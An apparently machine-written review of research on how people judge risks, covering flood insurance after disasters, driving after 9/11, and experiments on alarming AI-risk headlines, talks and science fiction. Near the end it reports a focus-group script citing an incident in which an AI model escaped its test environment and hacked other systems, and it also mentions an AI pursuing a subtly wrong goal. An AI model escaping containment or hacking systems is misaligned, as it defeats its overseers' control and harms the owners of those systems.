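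The near tie leaves some doubt about whether people search their memories for acquaintances. Sedlmeier and colleagues had explained the letter task by the same kind of shrunken frequency, without assuming that people recall examples. Acquaintances were also little help in many comparisons. In the later test of cancers and infections, participants could recall more cases of one disease than of the other in only 24% of pairs.

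Hertwig and colleagues also questioned whether the primary bias is really a bias. When they sorted causes of death by true frequency, people seemed to overestimate the rare ones and underestimate the common ones. When they sorted the same data by people's estimates, the pattern reversed, with people underestimating the causes they thought were rare and overestimating the ones they thought were common. Random error can produce both patterns, because some of the very low and very high estimates will be that extreme only by chance.

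Judging how common a cause of death is from deaths among acquaintances is reasonable when a person knows of enough cases. In all three countries, ranking causes by deaths among acquaintances came closer to the true ranking than ranking them by media coverage did. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people remember the death of a friend or relative whether it came from a plane crash or a heart attack, so the drama of a death is less likely to distort the sample.

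Pachur says in a press release from the Technical University of Munich (2024) that people can engage "consciously" with news reports and draw on other sources, but his data don't show that anyone consciously discounted the news. People may instead think of their own acquaintances first.

### Dread as a rival explanation

People might also judge a danger by how it makes them feel, without recalling any cases. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues call this the affect heuristic. Someone who uses it to compare two causes of death concludes that the one they dread more kills more people. This could produce the same errors as availability, since many memorable deaths are also frightening.

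Pachur and colleagues tested the two heuristics against each other in 2012. Thirty-three Swiss students judged which of two cancers killed more people, using pairs drawn from 24 types. They also reported how many cases of each they knew of personally and rated features that contribute to dread, such as whether people can control the risk. In pairs where both heuristics made a prediction, the number of known cases predicted the students' choices 74% of the time. Dread predicted them 54% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

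The students also said how much the government should spend to prevent one death from each cancer. The two heuristics did equally well on this question, at about 60% each. Feelings may matter more when people think about one person's death than when they think about an annual total.

The 85 participants in the other Swiss experiment judged the original 41 causes. Dread came much closer to known cases here, predicting which cause people thought killed more 77% of the time, against 82% for known cases. The two did about equally well on spending and on which cause posed "a higher risk of dying from it". Adding cases from the media to cases among acquaintances made the predictions worse. Both experiments relied on students, mostly women. They also measured memories and feelings without changing them, so they can't show that either one caused the judgments.

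### Technologies whose victims nobody knows

Most people probably don't know anyone who has been seriously harmed by an AI system. If people rely on cases from the media when they don't know of any personally, the news could distort beliefs about AI more than beliefs about heart disease. None of these studies tested this conjecture. They asked about familiar causes of death and didn't compare technologies by whether people knew any of their victims.

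Some of the Swiss results count against it. Participants knew almost nobody who had died in a flood, but recalled an average of 126 flood deaths from the media, more than for any other cause. Yet they typically estimated only 15 flood deaths a year in Switzerland, the same as for measles, for which they recalled no cases from the media. They recalled an average of 14 tornado deaths from the media but typically estimated zero in Switzerland. They probably knew that the disasters they had seen on television happened in other countries. People who read about an AI failure may have no such reason to disregard it.

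People who know of no cases among their acquaintances may also turn to dread. In the experiment with 41 causes, cases among acquaintances settled only 29% of the comparisons, and Pachur and colleagues found little sign that people used media cases for the rest. A rule that checks acquaintances first and then dread best described 35% of participants, and a rule that combines the two best described another 32%. However, none of the mixed rules the researchers compared included media cases.

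Dread may matter even more for AI because surveys usually ask how worried people are or how risky they think AI is, and seldom ask how many people it kills each year. A frightening story could raise people's worry and their ratings of risk without making AI accidents seem more frequent. To separate a story's effect on dread from its effect on estimates of frequency, researchers would have to vary which stories people read and measure the two separately.

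## Insurance and travel behaviour after disasters

People lose nothing by misjudging causes of death in a questionnaire, but homeowners who misjudge their flood risk may pay for insurance they don't need or for damage they can't afford. Economists have therefore used insurance sales to study how disasters change people's sense of risk. The most detailed study, *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014), found that Americans buy more flood insurance after a flood and then gradually drop it, even where the danger stays the same.

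### Flood insurance before and after a flood

The federal government sets American flood insurance prices, and a flood doesn't raise a home's premium. Homeowners decide each year whether to renew. Gallagher used yearly policy counts to compare communities that had a major flood with others in the same state and year.

The number of flood insurance policies per person was flat before a flood. It rose 8% in the year of the flood, peaked at 9% above its earlier level a year later, and then declined. Gallagher could no longer detect an effect nine years after the flood. When the same community flooded again, the pattern repeated. The effect was about the same whether a flood did a lot of damage or a little, so people didn't seem to be learning how costly floods are.

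A 9% rise is small in absolute terms because few Americans have flood insurance. In *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) report that more than half of counties had fewer than one policy per 100 homes in 2008. In those counties, a 9% rise would mean fewer than one extra policy per 1,000 homes.

People also bought insurance when a flood hit somewhere else in their television market, the area that receives the same local stations. Policies in these unflooded communities rose by about 3%, a third of the rise in flooded ones, and the effect lasted six years. Stations in markets with a major flood ran more than three times as many stories about floods as stations elsewhere. Because television markets can be large (the Minneapolis market stretches more than 400 miles), Gallagher could separate the effect of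 sharing a market with a flooded community from the effect of living near one. Once he accounted for the market, living near the flood made little difference, except in the closest county.

These homeowners didn't seem to consider how relevant the flood was to their own risk. They responded about equally whether or not it had hit the county whose flood history was most like their own. This fits availability better than careful learning. It also contrasts with Pachur's finding that media coverage did little to explain people's estimates of deaths. But Gallagher didn't observe who watched the news, and people in the same media market may also hear about floods from friends.

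### Remembering every flood or mostly the recent ones

To see whether the jump in insurance could be a justified update, Gallagher worked out what homeowners would believe if they followed Bayes' rule and remembered every flood:

estimated yearly chance = (S + α) / (t + α + β)

Here S is the number of floods in t years of records. α and β describe what the homeowner believed before seeing any records, as if the homeowner had already seen α years with a flood and β years without one.

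In a second version of the model, older years count for less. A year that was k years ago gets a weight of δᵏ, where δ is usually a number below 1:

estimated yearly chance = (S′ + α) / (t′ + α + β)

S′ is the total weight of the years with floods, and t′ is the total weight of all the years. If δ is 1, past years keep their full weight and the two versions are the same.

Suppose two towns each have 50 years of records with five floods, all in the first 20 years. Homeowners in both towns start with α = 1 and β = 9. In year 51 one town floods and the other doesn't, and then both stay dry. If homeowners remember every year, the flood raises their estimate of the yearly chance of a flood in the flooded town from (5 + 1) / (50 + 10), or 10%, to (6 + 1) / (51 + 10), or 11.5%.

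If δ is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, the old floods carry almost no weight, and all the years together count as about five, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The estimate before the new flood is therefore 1/15, or 6.7%, and the flood doubles it to 2/15, or 13.3%. A year later that flood counts as 0.8 of a flood, and the estimate falls to 1.8/15, or 12%.

| Years since the flood | Full memory: flooded town | Full memory: gap between towns | Fading memory: flooded town | Fading memory: gap between towns |
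|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 1.6 points | 13.3% | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 11.3% | 1.6 points | 12.0% | 5.3 points |
| 3 | 10.9% | 1.6 points | 10.1% | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 10.6% | 1.5 points | 8.9% | 2.2 points |
| 9 | 10.0% | 1.4 points | 7.6% | 0.9 points |

Gallagher compared flooded communities with unflooded ones, so the gap between the two towns' estimates matters most. With full memory, each dry year lowers both estimates and the gap hardly closes, but with fading memory, most of it is gone after nine years.

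Gallagher ran both versions of the model on the record of American floods since 1958. The full-memory version generally predicted too small a jump in insurance after a flood and too slow a decline afterwards. He tried several starting beliefs, and wherever the model fitted acceptably, it fitted best when older floods counted for less. *Structural Nested Mean Models Under Parallel Trends Assumptions* (2022) later estimated the effect of floods on insurance with a different statistical method and got broadly similar results.

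The model describes how much weight people seem to give old floods, but it doesn't explain why. People may find old floods harder to call to mind, as the availability heuristic would suggest, or they may wrongly believe that old floods no longer matter. Gallagher assumed that the risk is constant, and he found no sign that major floods cluster in neighbouring years. If the risk is constant, discounting old floods is a mistake, because a flood 30 years ago is as informative as one last year. Discounting old evidence can be justified in AI, where evidence goes out of date quickly.

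### Other reasons to buy insurance and drop it

Some people buy flood insurance after a disaster because they have to. Homeowners in high-risk areas who accept federal disaster grants must keep flood insurance for at least three years. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* (Kousky, 2017) found that hurricanes on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts raised insurance purchases by 7.2% the following year, and that the effect disappeared within three years. After accounting for the policies that aid rules required, the paper found that hurricanes raised voluntary purchases by only 1.5%.

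Aid rules can't easily explain all of Gallagher's results. Unflooded communities in the same television market also bought more insurance, and the effect in flooded communities lasted much longer than three years. But much of the rise and fall in insurance in flooded communities may have been due mainly to factors other than memory.

After Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York in 2012, researchers were able to separate required insurance purchases from voluntary ones. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, compared the official flood zone with land up to 250 metres outside it. Inside the zone, insurance take-up rose steeply, but the increase disappeared after three years. Between 50% and 70% of the increase came from cheap group policies for people receiving aid. When those policies ended, anyone who wanted to stay insured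 had to pay much more.

Outside the zone, where nobody had to buy insurance, the increase lasted. Areas mostly within the strip had about 26 policies per 100 buildings before the storm. That rose by about 17 in 2013 and stayed near the new level until at least 2021. Sandy flooded 32% of the buildings in the strip, and Petkov and Ortega think that many of the owners had not realised they were at risk. Cheap policies also made it easier for these owners to stay insured. Even so, they seem to have learned from the storm, and they had probably been underinsured before.

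Lenders also require insurance on homes in high-risk areas if the mortgage has federal backing. According to Michel-Kerjan and colleagues, banks ask for proof when they issue the mortgage but may not check that the owner renews. This could help explain why between a fifth and a third of new policies lapsed within a year. The requirement can't easily explain the jump after a flood, since it already applied before the flood.

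Insurance also lapses when people move. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that the median new policy lasted two to four years, while the median household had been in its home for five or six, so moving explains some lapses but leaves many unexplained. Gallagher found mixed evidence that migration explains the decline in insurance after a flood. Insurance fell faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers, but he found no significant difference between counties with high and low migration. He also showed that a model in which people remember every flood since they arrived, and know of none before, could match the pattern without any forgetting, because newcomers would replace people who had seen the flood.

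Prices don't explain the flood results well, because premiums barely changed after adjusting for inflation. They matter more for earthquake insurance in California. The California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Coverage Experience Five Year Trend* (2002) shows that the share of homeowners with earthquake cover fell from 33% in 1996 to 17% in 2000, after the 1994 Northridge earthquake. The fall is not clear evidence of fading memory, because insurers had lost so much money that they restricted what they sold. The biggest drop came in 1997, when most policyholders were moved to policies that covered less and rates went up. The department named price and coverage among the causes.

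In Oklahoma, the share of people with earthquake insurance rose from 4% before a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in 2011 to as much as 18% three years later, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Building codes work but earthquake preparedness remains an issue* (2014). Three years is too short to tell whether the increase would last.

House prices can reflect an area's long record of floods more than its latest flood. Bellaver, Costantini and colleagues (2025), in *Floods do not sink prices, historical memory does*, studied about 550,000 Italian home sales between 2016 and 2024. Individual floods did not lower prices in areas at risk, but repeated flooding over the years did, by up to 4% in the regions that flooded most often. Buying a house is a much bigger decision than renewing a policy, so buyers may look harder at an area's history. Sellers and banks also influence house prices, which makes prices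 a less direct measure of what any one person remembers.

### Driving instead of flying

Avoiding a frightening risk can lead people into a greater one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans flew 20% fewer miles in October, 17% fewer in November and 12% fewer in December than in the same months a year earlier. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer concluded that, in the first three months after the attacks, the number of people who died on the road because they avoided flying was higher than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes (256).

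Gigerenzer extended the analysis in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006). Traffic on rural interstate highways, which people use for long journeys, had been growing by 1% a year before the attacks. In the three months after them, it was 5.2% higher than a year earlier, and after a year the growth had stopped. Fatal crashes were above their usual level in each of the first 12 months, then returned to normal. Gigerenzer counted 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, which came to 1,595 additional deaths at 1.06 deaths per fatal crash.

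Gigerenzer cites an estimate that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight, which would make a 600-mile drive about 50 times as dangerous as flying. The attacks were real evidence that flying was riskier than people had thought, but driving those 600 miles for safety would have made sense only if the risk of flying had risen about fiftyfold.

It is less certain that people switched from flying to driving after the September 11 attacks. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a 2009 reanalysis by Su and colleagues, who found that total American driving grew after the attacks at about the same rate as its average since 1970, 2.9% a year. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where driving had not risen significantly but citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs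 had. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

Gigerenzer and a co-author replied in 2012 with figures for each state. According to Ayton and colleagues, monthly driving per person rose by 27.2 miles in the last three months of 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. The increase was largest in states with more highway per person and only weakly related to distance from New York. Deaths rose where driving rose, which makes a shift from planes to roads more plausible, but state totals can't show that the people who stopped flying were the ones who drove more. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a critique of the 2004 paper, raised this kind of objection. The figure of 1,595 deaths from avoiding planes also includes every extra death, though some may have had other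 causes.

Later attacks had different effects. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but road traffic and road deaths also fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer Underground journeys and 10.6% more cycling than they had predicted from earlier years. They estimated 214 additional cycling casualties in the second half of the year, but found no increase in car casualties. Whether fear leads to more deaths or injuries seems to depend partly on what other transport people can use.

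### How to look for the same pattern in AI

None of these studies measured precautions against AI. To look for the same rise and decline, researchers would need a dated incident and regular figures on precautions, such as the share of its budget each AI company spends on safety testing. They would also need similar companies that the incident affected less, for comparison. The pattern would be a jump in spending after the incident, then a return to the old level while the danger stayed the same.

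That last condition is hard to meet. A company might spend less because it had fixed the fault or because newer models no longer had it, and the cut would be justified. Researchers would need a separate measure of the danger to distinguish a justified cut from forgetting. Gallagher could compare television markets only because floods were local news. News of a serious AI incident could reach the whole industry within hours, so comparison companies would also be hard to find.

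Researchers would have to rule out the same non-psychological explanations as in the insurance studies. A temporary legal requirement could make spending rise and then fall, as disaster aid rules did. Staff who remembered the incident might leave, or testing might become cheaper, so a company could do the same amount for less money. Counting tests as well as spending would help rule out this last explanation. Government attention to AI could also rise and fall after an incident, but a law might stay in force long after attention faded.

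## Experiments with alarming news and arguments about AI

To study how people respond to alarming information about AI without waiting for an accident, researchers can show some people a frightening headline, story or talk, show others something different or nothing, and compare their answers. Psychologists' experiments on other subjects since the 1970s have had mixed results on whether vivid information persuades better than plain information, though many critics of AI scare stories assume it does.

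### Does vividness persuade?

Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, quote a 1982 review in which Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson called the effect of vividness in laboratory studies "weak if existent at all". Collins and colleagues suggested in 1988 why people believe in the effect anyway. In two experiments, participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but these messages changed their own attitudes no more than plain ones did.

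Most such experiments ask each participant to read one message, either vivid or plain, so the plain message gets about as much attention as the vivid one. Taylor and Thompson found better evidence for an effect of attention, in which people give more weight to something that stands out from its surroundings. Someone scrolling through twenty headlines may open only the one about an AI system that escaped from a test. That story can shape their beliefs because it is the only one they read, even if a dry summary would be at least as persuasive to people assigned to read it.

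Vivid details can also distract from the argument they are meant to support. In a 1993 experiment by Frey and Eagly, students who received a concretely worded editorial agreed with it less than students who received an abstract one.

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions by 0.39. Without the most extreme results, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. They treated this as confirmation of the effect, though it had shrunk by nearly half. They also left out studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is.

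Vividness had a larger effect on attitudes toward positive subjects, such as products for sale, than toward negative ones, such as disease. If the same holds for AI, vividness would help a product launch more than it would help a warning. The effect was also larger in studies where people remembered more of the message, as expected from the availability heuristic, but only eight studies of attitudes had measured memory.

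*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* summarises a direct test on AI risk that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read a short story about one danger, such as deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed a single victim and the others gave statistics. Every story raised concern, but the stories about victims raised it more. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, which statistically explained the difference in concern. However, participants may have rated a story as vivid because it worried them, so the ratings can't show which came first. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one the researchers had not based on real news.

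Making a danger feel closer does not reliably change what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people wrote a personal scenario about a distant policy problem with help from AI. Compared with reading an expert's scenario, writing one made the problem feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in the science funding experiment and 0.38 in the satellite cybersecurity experiment. The effects on policy attitudes differed much more, at 0.16 and 0.54 respectively.

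### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

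One group in each experiment read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ between groups only in subject.

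Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings compared with reading nothing. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers adjusted their p-values for the number of tests.

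| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
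| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, which is 7% of the distance from the bottom to the top. It is also unclear what the capability question measured, because it asked participants how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledged that this might mix likelihood with impact. Someone can think AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking it probably will.

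Only one result in the table suggests that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. This difference fell just short of significance after adjustment and did not appear in the larger third experiment. Whatever they had read, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and thought present harms were more likely. They expected the two to have about equally large impacts.

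This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract readers from present harms. But the readers didn't have to choose which risks to attend to, as editors with limited space and legislators with limited time do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, likewise accepts that the result weighs against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction draws funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

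The experiments also can't show whether the rise in concern reflected bias. A headline reporting that prominent scientists fear extinction is new evidence only for readers who didn't already know this, so researchers would have to ask participants beforehand what they had heard. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, had probably seen such warnings in the news. The experiments therefore measured the effect of a few more headlines, which could be much smaller than the effect of the first ones.

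Longer texts can shift broader opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less faith in safety testing (a Bayes factor of 37), but the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which could account for some of that shift. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed, even though the excerpts covered dangers on that scale.

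Another 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it as thinking and deciding like a person. This wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style, which fits the weak results for vividness.

### The Harvard talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what appears to be a much larger change. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and drawing out his case, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

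About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That figure makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. A median in the central ranges can therefore move only in 20-point jumps, and a few people crossing 60% can be enough to move it. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

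| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

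Newcomers changed their estimates most, and the self-described experts hardly changed theirs. Justified updating would produce this pattern, since the argument was new mainly to the newcomers. But vividness could produce it too, since people who had read a lot about AI risk had probably already encountered its most frightening scenarios. Kestin and Soares also note that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. They take this as a sign of genuine belief updating, but a gripping story could also make people more confident.

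The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and their initial estimates were unusual. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%, though that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. The Harvard result is therefore weak evidence of how the general public would respond. The comparison also omits half of the audience, including 40 people who completed only the first survey. Some of them may have left because the talk didn't impress them.

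The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed without the talk. People sometimes pick a different range when they answer the same question twice, and an hour of thinking about extinction might raise their estimates whatever the speaker argued. Audience members may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

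Under Bayes' rule, nobody should expect a talk to leave them more worried on balance, so an average rise of 12 points among people with little familiarity could be a sign of bias. But they all heard the same speaker, and they may all have found his case stronger than they had reason to expect. Researchers would need to test many talks, including some by people who think the danger is small, to learn whether listeners' views shift predictably or this talk was unexpectedly persuasive.

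At Harvard, everyone got the argument, the vivid scenarios and the speaker's presence together. Separating the effect of the argument from the effect of its vividness would require a different comparison. One audience could hear the argument in plain language, another the argument with vivid scenarios, a third only the scenarios, and a fourth a talk on something else.

### Whether extinction messages fail

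Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such messages don't move the public to act, for three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and so find rapid AI progress unrealistic, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

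Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting from harms that people can easily picture, citing the availability heuristic in support. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several well-publicised warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They acknowledge that such a story may make deaths of this kind seem more common than they are, but think it can still help campaigners by making AI a more prominent political issue.

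An October 2025 study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked from each set the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last.

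This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme would come last even if all six moved people strongly. It also records what people expect would move them, and Collins and colleagues' experiments suggest that people judge this badly. One of the more personal messages, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so poorly that it pulled down the average for mental health.

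Hoes and Gilardi's results fit the ranking, since their participants also took present harms more seriously than catastrophe. The results fit the psychological explanation less well. If people recoiled from reminders of death, headlines about human extinction should not have made catastrophe seem more possible, but they did. The Harvard audience's beliefs shifted the same way, although people who strongly avoid the subject would not have attended. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three barriers applies to AI. Their claim that extinction messages fail to produce action may still be right, because people can believe in a danger and do nothing about it.

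Hearing about a real incident may make an AI catastrophe easier to believe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which the messaging firm Engagious had liberals and conservatives react to scripts about AI risk. In July 2026, the script supported its warnings about catastrophe with statements by AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced those statements with an account of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

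Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to versions at random, so the incident may not fully explain the reaction. The reaction may also have been reasonable rather than biased, since an AI system that has escaped is better evidence that others could escape than an executive's warning is. In the first round, participants supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may be able to win support for regulation without convincing people of that danger.

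### How long the effects last

None of these experiments on messages about AI reports a later follow-up. The best recent evidence on how long persuasion lasts comes from conversations about other subjects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, about 14% of AI's original effect on attitudes remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

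If beliefs about AI catastrophe faded at the same rate, the 0.28-point rise in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment would shrink to about 0.04. This is only an illustration, because reading headlines is very different from conversation, and people who follow the news constantly get new reminders. Vivid messages may also fade more slowly than plain ones. Blondé and Girandola describe an earlier study in which vividness did not affect people's judgments at first but did after a delay, when they had to rely on memory. Surveys taken minutes after reading would not detect such a delayed effect.

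## Science fiction and what people can imagine

Films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* make an AI takeover easy to picture. If that makes a takeover seem likely, the films could make people more afraid of AI.

### From picturing an event to expecting it

In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) proposed that people answer some questions about the future by running a kind of mental model. To judge whether American troops will seize Saudi Arabia's oilfields, for example, someone might try to imagine how the present situation could lead to an invasion. If a plausible sequence of events comes to mind easily, the invasion seems likely.

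Kahneman and Tversky had little data on the errors this would cause, but they made some predictions. They thought people judge a story mostly by its least plausible step and pay little attention to the number of steps. A story with ten steps may seem convincing if each step has a 90% chance of following from the last, but the chance that all ten happen is only 35%. They also expected people to underestimate events that could come about in many unlikely ways. If a disaster has 50 independent possible causes, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 64%, even though no single story about it sounds plausible. They also expected people to favour stories with dramatic turning points and to underestimate the results of slow change.

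A film about a robot uprising shows one dramatic path to catastrophe, and viewers may judge the danger from AI by how believable that path seems. They may overestimate the danger if they find the film believable, or underestimate it if they find the film silly and can't think of another path.

Early experiments found that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict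 a better win–loss record. Some students in each experiment also had to explain the imagined outcome, but this made no further difference.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012; first published in 1985) had people imagine catching an illness. The illness seemed more likely when its symptoms were easy to picture and less likely when they were hard to picture. Similarly, in two later experiments reported in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors took a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. If the same holds for AI, asking people to imagine an abstract failure, such as a system pursuing a subtly wrong goal, could make them less worried about it.

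More recent experiments have found less evidence that imagining an event changes how people judge its risk. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, asked some of their 277 participants in Norway to imagine sitting in a restaurant on holiday abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire nearby. These people rated the risk of terrorist attacks no higher than people who thought about terrorism in general terms or did no exercise. Terrorism may already be vivid to most people, so Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, tested floods and extreme temperatures with 170 participants. Again, imagining a specific personal experience made no difference.

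Both experiments were preregistered, but they had only enough participants to detect a fairly large effect, about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one. In the climate experiment, the imagining exercise barely made people's thoughts more vivid (5.5 versus 5.2 on a seven-point scale). Participants also rated how risky it would be *if* they experienced more floods, which mainly measures how bad they think floods are and reveals little about how likely they think floods are.

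In a pilot survey for the climate experiment, tourists who found the consequences of climate events easier to imagine thought those events more likely, with a correlation of 0.44. But people may find an event easy to picture because they already expect it and have thought about it often.

### Killer robots and a friendly one

The most direct test of whether science fiction makes people fear AI was about weapons that could kill without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare the public. In Good Authority, the political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe an experiment they published in 2018 with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked everyone which of a list of popular films and series they had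 seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on the weapons, which would remind them of the films, and half answered it afterwards.

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had first been reminded of the films. This pattern appeared only among the most devoted viewers, and a result from one subgroup needs to be replicated.

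In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that the "killer robots" label did not increase support for a ban, though it seemed to affect press coverage of the campaign. Carpenter and Young concluded that Americans' opposition comes from legitimate fears about the weapons, and they noted that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. Their experiment doesn't quite show that, because nearly all the participants had presumably known about murderous robots for years, and one more reminder may have added little. People may also not know where their fears came from.

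In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues had 29 people watch the full film *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his care robot, and 27 watch a science fiction comedy with no robots. Afterwards, both groups rated how clear an idea they had of robots that care for the elderly, how well such robots fitted their values, and how willing they would be to use one.

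The robot film gave people a much clearer idea of care robots, by 1.0 points on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But it did not make them significantly more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points right after the film (p = 0.54) and 0.12 points two weeks later (p = 0.65).

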